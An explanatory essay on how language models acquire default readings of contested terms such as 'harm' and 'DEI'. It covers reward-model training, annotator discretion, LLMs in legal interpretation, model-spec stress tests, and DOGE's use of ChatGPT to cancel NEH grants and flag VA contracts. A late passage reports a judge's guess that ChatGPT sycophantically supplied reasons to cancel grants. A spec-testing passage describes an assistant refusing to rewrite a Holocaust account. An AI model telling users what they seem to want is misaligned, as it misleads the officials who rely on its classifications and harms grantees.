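A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) give the example "For a long time I went to bed", after which a good model gives "early" a high probability and "crackers" a low one. The same training teaches the model which events people tend to call harmful. But court judgments, medical journals and online arguments use "harm" in different ways, and learning to predict all of them doesn't teach the model which one a hospital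 means.

Developers next train the model on example requests paired with good answers, and then on ratings of answers by human annotators. These ratings can change how the model interprets a word without anyone defining that word. Suppose annotators compare two lists of harmed patients, and only one includes a patient who was frightened but not injured. If they prefer the list that includes this patient, training will push the model towards a broader reading of "harm".

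To use such choices on a large scale, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(annotator prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀)))

If annotators choose the longer list three times out of four, the reward model learns to score it about 1.1 higher than the shorter one, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)) is about 0.75. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. The assistant may produce the longer list nearly every time, even though annotators chose the shorter one a quarter of the time.

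A written specification can enter training too. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises answers using a randomly chosen principle, and later judges which of two answers fits a principle better. The model's existing interpretation of "harm" therefore helps train the next model. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) warn that replacing human annotators with reasoning models is risky where disagreement between people matters.

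The operator can still change the result with a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message and the user normally can't see. A hospital could write "harm includes distress" there today, much as the travel company's prompt about caring for animals changed what models booked. The change would apply only to that hospital's assistant.

If an assistant leaves frightened patients off its list, outsiders can rarely tell which of these sources is responsible. Waldon and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their training data and much of their code private. But some collections of ratings are public, so researchers can study what annotators did.

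### How much the annotators decide

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, examined two of these collections, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and a safety collection called PKU-SafeRLHF. They define alignment discretion as the latitude that annotators have to decide which answer is better. Each comparison consists of a request and two answers. For each one, the researchers asked GPT-4o which answer better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty, and let it choose neither. They sorted the comparisons into three groups:

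- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other. In an emergency, for example, "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number".
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" does better at referring people to experts.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of comparisons, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Annotators need discretion under indifference as well as conflict, so the share of conflicts understates how much they decide.

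Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. If an annotator with a preference picks the disfavoured answer in 30 of 200 consensus comparisons, their arbitrariness is 15%. An annotator who tossed a coin would average 50%.

When two principles conflict, they measure how often the annotator sides with each. Suppose avoiding harm conflicts with being helpful in 100 comparisons, and the annotator sides with avoiding harm in 80. Avoiding harm then has a "supremacy" of 0.8 over being helpful. To rank all the principles, the researchers give each one a weight, much like a chess player's rating. They put these weights into the reward model's formula in place of scores, and choose the values that best fit the observed results. A supremacy of 0.8 requires a gap of about 1.39 between the two weights. If being helpful also has a supremacy of 0.8 over protecting free speech,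 the weights predict that the annotator will side with avoiding harm over protecting free speech 94% of the time.

Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. Suppose people rank avoiding harm first, honesty second and helpfulness third, while a model swaps honesty and helpfulness. They disagree about one of the three pairs, so the discrepancy is 33%. For two unrelated rankings, it would be 50% on average.

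The table gives both measures as percentages, with discrepancy measured against the human annotators.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy, Anthropic data | Discrepancy, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3 8B before training with a reward model | 66.1 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
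| Llama-3 8B after that training | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

The reward model learned people's priorities fairly well, but Llama-3 didn't learn them from training with a reward model. Annotators' judgments can therefore be lost when their ratings are used to train an assistant. The evidence is limited, because the test asked Llama-3 to compare answers, and its choices were no less arbitrary than coin flips. A small model that is bad at comparing answers might still write answers that suit people's priorities.

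In Anthropic's data, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The commercial models mostly gave top priority to supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views. Part of the difference may arise because GPT-4o judged how the principles applied. GPT-4o shows almost no arbitrariness because it is compared with a consensus based on its own judgments, and an annotator who reads "cruelty" more broadly than GPT-4o does will look arbitrary.

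### Does ordinary usage give ordinary meaning?

Ordinary people wrote much of the text that models learn from, so one might expect models to interpret words as ordinary people do. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, made this argument in 2024 in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* James Snell, a landscaper, had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. When someone was later injured, he wanted his insurer to treat the claim as arising from "landscaping". The court ruled against him on another ground, which was that his insurance application had denied that he built playground equipment (Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

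Newsom agreed with the decision but wrote separately about the word. He proposed considering whether models "might—might—inform the interpretive analysis," in text reproduced by EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024). He reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from writing that ranges from Hemingway's novels to gossip magazines. In a later case about whether threatening someone with a gun "physically restrained" them, he described models as a possible supplement to dictionaries.

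Waldon and colleagues argue that judges shouldn't ask a chatbot directly what a legal term means. They reject four assumptions behind the practice: that training text reflects natural usage, that developers optimise chatbots for correct statements about language, that chatbots can accurately summarise their training text, and that they are less biased than older tools. The rating stage supports their doubt about the second assumption, because it rewards answers that annotators like. The researchers also tried to get biased answers about the terms in Newsom's two cases, and found that very slight changes to a prompt could reverse a chatbot's answer. A judge could therefore get a particular answer by accident or on purpose, but two terms are too few to show how often this would happen.

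In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with 138 insurance disputes, 15 models and nine ways of asking each question. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, and another asked whether the model disagreed that he was not covered. The answer stayed the same across all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

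This standard is strict, because double negatives can confuse people too, and the people in the comparison answered only one version. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time.

GPT-4 matched human judgments best when given the simplest question. Its answers explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered. With a cutoff fitted to the human answers, they predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes, whereas always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor filled a bath with paint, the bath cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. GPT-4's answers strongly favoured counting this as an "escape of water" from an "internal source", but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

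Purushothama and colleagues also discuss a study in which Eric Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items from real cases. He concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. The two studies' figures are similar, so the dispute is mainly about what to compare them with. Purushothama and colleagues think one error in every six cases defeats the purpose of consulting a model. Martínez compares that rate with the errors of judges. His comparison is fairer to the model, though a judge also gives reasons that a higher court can review.

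Newer models seem steadier. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answers relatively little when the wording changed, but still diverged from people's judgments. A model's default can therefore be stable and still differ from the ordinary one.

The training text can't fully explain a model's answers either. Gemma 7B classified 39 of the 138 claims as covered before instruction training and 131 afterwards, while Llama-3 8B went from 80 to none. A majority of people considered the claim covered in 84 cases. These swings may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to everything, but they show that later training can outweigh whatever a model has learned about ordinary words.

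Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) question whether asking a model measures ordinary meaning at all. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that models mostly repeat what people say about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, rather than reflect how people use them. The difference could be large for "person" or "harm", because much of what people write about those words is meant to win an argument.

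Unstable answers can still be reasonable. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked three models who should win each of 500 legal disputes. The models contradicted themselves on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis. Some of these disputes presumably had good arguments on both sides, which a single answer would have hidden.

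For that reason, a model may be more useful for finding possible readings of a term than for choosing one. Waldon and colleagues suggest that judges use models to find arguments they have overlooked. Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning*, proposes generating many answers about a term and looking for patterns among them. A hospital could use either method to discover that "harm" might include distress, and then decide for itself whether to count it.

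### Testing a written specification

Developers can also try to settle a meaning by writing it down. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that the written principles don't settle. They had models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a manager asks for a paragraph that promises the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs. Doing exactly what the manager asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

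Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how far each answer supported each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores for whichever value divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 6 and the other six score 3. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

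Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models, including o3, which was also one of the five being tested, voted on whether each answer complied. All five models failed in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. In response to a request about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer emphasised fairness and another emphasised the market. Both broke the rule to "assume an objective point of view". The researchers note that what counts as objective is open to interpretation, and that a truly neutral position may not exist.

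The three models that judged compliance also disagreed about what the Spec required. Each pair gave the same verdict on about 68% to 77% of answers. Together, the three scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In one case, a user asked an assistant to turn a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into slang and emojis, and the assistant declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because OpenAI's Spec lets a model push back against requests that don't serve the user's interests, while Claude 4 Sonnet called it a violation because the Spec lets users transform their own material. Neither passage settles whether such a version would be faithful enough to her account.

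The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so the failure rates don't describe everyday use. Even for the generated requests, in 76% of a random sample, all five models passed. The models and the Spec date from 2025, and OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Still, the disagreements are good evidence that a long, detailed document can leave its key terms open to interpretation.

### Rewriting the rules

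*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes an exchange in which GPT-4 played a robot running a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. GPT-4 was told of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic and locked a couple in the lift for their safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there could do more harm than good. Either action could count as following the same laws.

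To measure how far a rule leaves its application open, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* uses entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y, such as "complies" or "doesn't comply". With twelve interpreters, D is 1 if they split evenly, about 0.41 if eleven agree and one dissents, and 0 if all agree.

The researchers took 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models usually preferred broad readings, but most leaned towards a narrow reading of a rule against toxicity, racism, sexism and "other forms of harm". A model's default reading of a word can therefore depend on both the word and the rule it appears in.

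One remedy was to tell the models how to interpret the rules. The researchers wrote twelve methods based on legal practice, including a narrow one that keeps to a rule's text and a broad one that follows its purpose, and tried them on the five rules that had divided the models most. For each rule, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no method to follow. But the benefit varied, and only a few methods helped with the rule that answers should show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

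The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. This time, a single model served as all twelve interpreters, judging each conversation once under each method. In one version, a smaller model proposed ten rewrites and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement, repeating this for up to ten rounds. In another, they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original wording. The table shows the average entropy for five rules across 5,000 new conversations.

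| What the original required | What the rewrite requires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
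| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72% to 95%. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning for these five rewrites.

### Agreement without correctness

The first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a ban, which may explain much of the gain. A strict interpreter could say that a recipe for lentil soup breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but nobody could say that the recipe promotes torture. If most of the conversations were as harmless as the recipe, the interpreters could agree about nearly all of them and still be divided on the difficult ones. The ban also requires less of the assistant. An assistant that translated a speech in praise of slavery without comment would fail to oppose slavery but might not be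 promoting it.

The rewritten rule about threats to humanity has a different problem, because it adds the word "harm". The interpreters agreed more after the change, although nobody had told them whether harm to humanity includes harm to people not yet born. They were all the same model with different instructions, so they may have shared its default reading of "harm". The researchers could define "harm", but the definition would probably need words like "injury" or "wellbeing", whose meanings people also dispute.

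If the hospital adopted the simple definition of harm as an injury that needs treatment, its assistant would sort the 10,000 incident reports with very little disagreement but leave out the 300 about frightened patients. Entropy measures only whether interpreters reach the same verdict, so it can't show whether leaving out those reports is a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the result the rule's author intended. An author can also be mistaken about what harm is, and an assistant that carried out the author's intention perfectly would repeat the mistake.

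Consistency still has value, because two frightened patients on different wards would get the same treatment and their families could predict it. Writing the definition down also makes it easier to criticise. A nurse who reads "an injury that needs treatment" can object at once that it omits frightened patients, but she might have to go through the reports herself to discover an unwritten default.

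The hospital could also record why it chose its definition. Legislators often leave such records, and courts use them when a statute's words don't settle a case. The researchers note that Constitutional AI has no equivalent. If the hospital had written that it wanted the list to plan staffing for its treatment rooms, the assistant would have a reason to leave out the frightened patients. The same definition would work badly if the hospital wanted to know whom to apologise to.

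## What happened when officials left a key term undefined?

In 2025 two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump created to cut federal spending, used language models to identify grants and contracts to cancel. One did not define his key term, and the other defined his only partly. Most people who rely on an assistant's default definition leave no public record of it, but in these cases a lawsuit and a journalist's source made the prompts and many of the answers public.

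### From a short description to a cancelled grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) gives federal money to scholars, museums and archives. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and some related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. They had not cancelled any grants by 12 March, when Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the agency's leaders.

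The federal judge Colleen McMahon, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), reconstructed what happened next from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". The process went like this:

1. Fox took each grant's short description from the NEH spreadsheet. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.
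2. He gave the description to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be factual, start with "Yes" or "No", and explain itself in under 120 characters.
3. He pasted the explanations, word for word, into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale".
4. He combined these answers with the staff's ratings to make lists of grants to cancel and grants to keep. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the second list.
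5. Fox sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused.
6. In the first three days of April, DOGE emailed the termination notices, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists. DOGE spared only about 40 from the Biden years, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

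Fox never told ChatGPT what "DEI" meant, and he admitted he was unsure how it understood the term. ChatGPT didn't ask him to define it. Models rarely ask such questions, and the format he had set didn't allow them.

Some of the answers are hard to follow. One project used special imaging to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses from damaged manuscripts. ChatGPT classed it as DEI because it would give insight into Jewish thought. ChatGPT also classed as DEI a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes between 1950 and 1980. Its explanation repeated that the industry had influenced city officials and affected waste management, then added "#DEI". A study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs was also classed as DEI, and McMahon thought this was apparently because it was about a threatened ethnic and religious group.

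Two grants for veterans are more revealing because they are so similar. One funded discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences in several wars, and the other funded discussions of war literature among veterans and residents of West Texas. ChatGPT answered yes for the first, citing its recognition of Chinese American veterans, and no for the second, saying that it "focuses on veterans". The projects differ in other ways too, but the explanations suggest that ChatGPT answered yes for the first because it concerned an ethnic group.

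### Who answers for the model's reading?

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful because the government had penalised grantees for views it disliked and had sorted grants by race, religion, sex and similar traits, and because DOGE had no legal authority over NEH grants.

The government had argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers wholesale. The government couldn't point to a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief. She held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

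This settles who is responsible for the classifications, at least in her court. But Fox, like the county official whose total left out the unborn, was responsible for an interpretation he had never chosen and couldn't describe.

The government would still have lost the case if it had defined DEI. McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether the label was correct, because DOGE marked a grant for termination once it had the label. A careful definition might have spared the grant on the history of plastics, but by her reasoning, cancelling a grant that really did promote DEI would still have punished the grantee for a viewpoint.

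She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from acting on them, but she did not order immediate payment. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, reports that the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and must comply with the ruling during the appeal. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal, which ACLS (2026) says concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

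The grantees could not have learned any of this from their letters. The notice quoted in the opinion told them that their grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The court also had trouble finding out. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned AI, and then about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to look again. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* quotes one of her later orders, which ends "Produce the documents now." A scholar who wanted to argue that a project on Roman law wasn't DEI had to sue to learn that it had been labeled DEI.

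### "Direct patient care"

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals and buys services from thousands of companies. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. DOGE assigned the VA review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and had a first version of a script to flag contracts on his second day. ProPublica, which obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, reports that he thought it was impossible to meet the deadline by hand.

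The script showed an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted facts such as the contract's number and value. It then read the same text again and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for something the department could cancel. The main test was whether the contract directly supported patient care.

Lavingia explained what he meant more fully than Fox did. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, he described many kinds of direct patient care and listed tasks he thought VA staff could easily take over. But his descriptions used new terms that he didn't define, such as "critical" medical equipment and treatments of "proven efficacy". Lieber's housekeeper would have had the same trouble explaining what a fair price for soupmeat was.

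The model marked several contracts for internet service as munchable. It described one as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and added that staff could probably do the work themselves. This is a defensible reading of "direct", since an internet connection doesn't treat patients, but it is no help in deciding what a hospital can do without. Nobody involved seems to have thought that hospitals don't need the internet, so this was more a failure of the common sense that normally fills gaps in an instruction than a dispute over a contested concept.

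In the second, worse example, the first pass had recorded every field for a contract as "not found". The model still labelled the contract munchable, citing a lack of evidence "that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and assuming that it covered administrative work. The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, and its text described them as "critical safety devices". The model had to label the contract without any information about it, and it treated that lack of information as a reason to cancel. Lavingia could have avoided this by adding a third label for contracts that the model couldn't classify.

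Some of the script's mistakes were factual errors rather than matters of interpretation. It listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone could have checked the figures in a public database.

### What "human review" was worth

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that none ended "without human review" and that he only passed a list to VA employees, with the munchable contracts at the top. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he added. The VA's press secretary said that contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times.

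ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The reviewers may have had their own reasons for cancelling these contracts, so the cancellations don't refute the claim about review. But many employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions, and members of Congress had asked for details of the cancellations without success. Outsiders can't tell whether the review was a real check without knowing how many flagged contracts the reviewers kept.

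In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. It isn't known whether the people who reviewed his list had more time or space.

In the NEH case, McDonald looked at the results and objected to some of them, but his objections changed nothing because Fox and Cavanaugh had the final say. In testimony, he agreed that several of the rationales made no sense. A review can correct a model's reading of a term only if the reviewer knows that the model supplied one, has enough information to judge it and has the power to overrule it. McDonald didn't know the model had supplied a reading and couldn't overrule it, and he arguably lacked the information to judge it too.

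### Five possible causes

The model's default reading of "DEI" or "patient care" is only one possible cause of the odd results. Other possible causes are the words "at all", the thin descriptions, its tendency to tell users what they seem to want, and officials who were determined to make cuts.

The officials' determination may explain most of the losses at the NEH, where McDonald said the aim was "a clean slate". McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE labelled as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. If all of them were among the 1,477 on the cancellation lists, about 420 grants were listed without the label. Only about 40 grants survived, so a grant without the label still had roughly a 91% chance of being listed (420 out of 460). According to Cavanaugh's testimony, every grant with the label was listed. Many of the grants that ChatGPT called DEI would probably have been cancelled even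 without the label.

The estimate is crude. Grants with and without the label may have differed in ways that affected their chances, so the estimate can't show what would have happened to any particular grant. It is still a good reason not to treat the 1,057 as the number of grants lost because of ChatGPT's default.

Trump's order told agencies to identify grantees that received money to "provide or advance" DEI, but Fox's words "at all" broadened the question to any relation to DEI. A radio archive of Boston Pops concerts preserves cultural heritage, which someone could connect with inclusion if they tried. Even with so remote a link, "yes" may be a correct answer to the question Fox typed. If so, Fox made the mistake by treating "relates at all to DEI" as if it meant "promotes DEI".

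An undefined term doesn't always lead to too many cancellations. At the VA, Lavingia also told the model to flag DEI contracts without defining DEI, yet it flagged very few. A contract needed some sign of DEI to be flagged on that ground, and procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages are unlikely to mention the subject. For patient care, those same pages had the opposite effect, as happened with the ceiling lifts, because a contract needed some sign of patient care to be spared. The result depends partly on which answer the model gives when the text doesn't mention the subject.

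McMahon suggested one last possible cause. ChatGPT might have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It would explain the answer about the history of plastics, where the stated reason has no visible connection with DEI. But this was a judge's untested guess. Fox's question was worded neutrally, and ChatGPT didn't say yes to everything, as its answer about the West Texas veterans shows.

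ChatGPT's explanations can't establish why it answered as it did. Fox required each reply to begin with "Yes" or "No", and a language model writes its reply in order. Unless the version he used did some hidden reasoning beforehand, it produced the verdict before the explanation. "Insight into Jewish thought" may have led to the "yes", or it may only be the best justification available once the "yes" was written.

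The causes also overlap, because the wish for cuts had shaped the wording of the instructions. Lavingia recalled that he probably added some of them after a colleague at DOGE complained that the script wasn't "aggressive enough", and ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Someone who saw only the list of flagged contracts could easily mistake the effect of that wording for the model's own default.

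### Whose definition did ChatGPT use?

The court record contains at least three accounts of what DEI is. McMahon cites Merriam-Webster, which describes values and policies aimed at "a group culture of equitable and inclusive treatment". She also quotes an appeals court, which said that DEI conveys the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. Fox gave a third account when he testified that a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana, was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." When asked how he identified a minority, he mentioned a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender".

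The table compares ChatGPT's answers with plausible answers under each account, leaving aside the words "at all".

| Grant | Dictionary | Appeals court | Fox | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writings attributed to Moses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| History of plastics in cities | No | No | No | Yes |
| Persecution of the Uyghurs | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese American veterans | Arguably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
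| Veterans and residents of West Texas | No | No | No | No |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | No | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Recordings of the Boston Pops | No | No | No | Yes |

Fox's account fits these examples best, and only the plastics and the concerts clearly fall outside it. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT's default, because McMahon chose most of the examples to show how incoherent the classifications were. Fox also gave his account later, in a lawsuit, so he may have taken it from the answers he was defending. But if he already held this view in March 2025, leaving "DEI" undefined made little difference to the Moses manuscripts or the Uyghur study, because he would have labeled them the same way himself.

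Unlike Fox, McDonald didn't think the Colfax documentary was DEI, though nobody disputed what the film was about. "DEI" is therefore contested in at least some of these cases, and however a model classifies the film, its answer will match one official's view and contradict the other's.

### Rerunning the prompts

An experiment could separate several of these causes. Fox's question is in the court's opinion and Lavingia published his full prompt online, so researchers could give a model the same questions and change one thing at a time. They could add the dictionary's definition of DEI, or Fox's. They could change "relate at all to" to "mainly promote", or replace the short description with a full application. To test for sycophancy, they could tell the model in some runs that the user hopes to find grants related to DEI, and in others that the user hopes to find unrelated ones, then check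 whether the answers change to match. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they would need to run each version several times.

In an invented example, the original question produces 90 yeses for 100 grants. Adding the dictionary's definition cuts this to 60, while changing "relate at all to" to "mainly promote", without any definition, cuts it to 40. The loose wording would then have mattered more than the missing definition. If Fox's own definition left the total at 90 and the list nearly unchanged, the model's default reading would be close to his. If every definition produced the same list, the researchers would need another explanation, perhaps the descriptions or sycophancy.

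The plastics grant would be a useful check. If the model still classed it as DEI under all three definitions, the answer would look like an error, since no default reading of the term could explain it.

Such an experiment might only describe later models, because OpenAI changes its models often and the version Fox used may no longer be available. It also couldn't show what DOGE would have done with a shorter list. Few grants without the label survived, so DOGE might have cancelled most of the omitted grants on other grounds. Repeating the experiment wouldn't settle whether a film about a massacre of Black Americans counts as DEI, because that dispute is over which of the compared definitions to use.

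Before he cancelled anything, Fox could have run a small version of the test on 50 grants with two definitions, which would have required only 100 answers. Somebody at the NEH would then have needed to decide about any grant whose label changed with the definition, as the label for the Moses manuscripts grant probably would have.

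## How does one default spread across many deployments?

In the NEH case, one official asked a model one question, and the model's reading of "DEI" affected grants across the agency. A default can also spread between organisations, since many can use the same model. Those that use different models can still get the same reading, because developers train on much the same text with similar methods. People who work with a model can also pick up its usage and put it into the text that later models learn from.

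Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar mistakes. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field if they all grow the same variety.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose 1,000 organisations each deploy an assistant, and each assistant has a 10% chance of misreading some term. If the errors are independent, about 100 assistants will be wrong, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If all the assistants share one reading, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are wrong and a 90% chance that none are. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 300.

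The difference is greater for someone who depends on several organisations. Suppose five employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. All five will wrongly reject her once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they share a default and so make the same errors.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose that with probability ρ all the organisations use one shared reading, and otherwise each arrives at its own. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two organisations' errors, and the standard deviation is

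√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of organisations and p is the chance that a reading is wrong.

| ρ | Average number wrong out of 1,000 | Standard deviation | Chance that all five employers wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 190 | About 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 |

Sharing an interpretation across deployments doesn't make errors more common on average. It can make them easier to fix, because a developer can correct a shared mistake for everyone at once instead of separate mistakes having to be found one by one. But until then, an applicant rejected by mistake has nowhere else to apply, and no employer can notice the mistake by comparing its results with a competitor's.

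People disagree about which readings of a contested concept are wrong, but we can still calculate how a shared default changes the number of organisations on each side. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 60% chance of counting frightened patients as harmed, and they choose independently, about 600 will count them and 400 won't. If the hospitals share a default, either all 1,000 will count them or none will.

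### One model in many offices

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. Previously, people concerned about monoculture worried mainly about shocks, such as a change in the economy that made every lender's credit scores wrong at once. The paper models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate ranking that is the same for both.

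An invented example shows how the more accurate ranking can do harm. Suppose three people apply, one good and two equally bad. A firm's own ranking puts the good applicant first two times in three, and otherwise second or third with equal probability. The shared algorithm puts the good applicant first 80% of the time, second 10% of the time and third 10% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the good applicant whenever it ranks that person last, so one of them hires the good applicant 90% of the time. If each firm makes its own ranking, the firm that hires first misses the good applicant a third of the time, but the other firm then has an independent 75% chance of preferring the good applicant to the remaining bad one. One of the two firms therefore hires the good applicant about 92% of the time. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

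| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen however accurate the firms' own rankings are, provided two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second does better on average if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

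The theorem shows only that such a loss is possible, and in the example it is less than two percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both models assume that each applicant has a true value to the employer, so they don't cover employers who disagree about what makes someone a good colleague.

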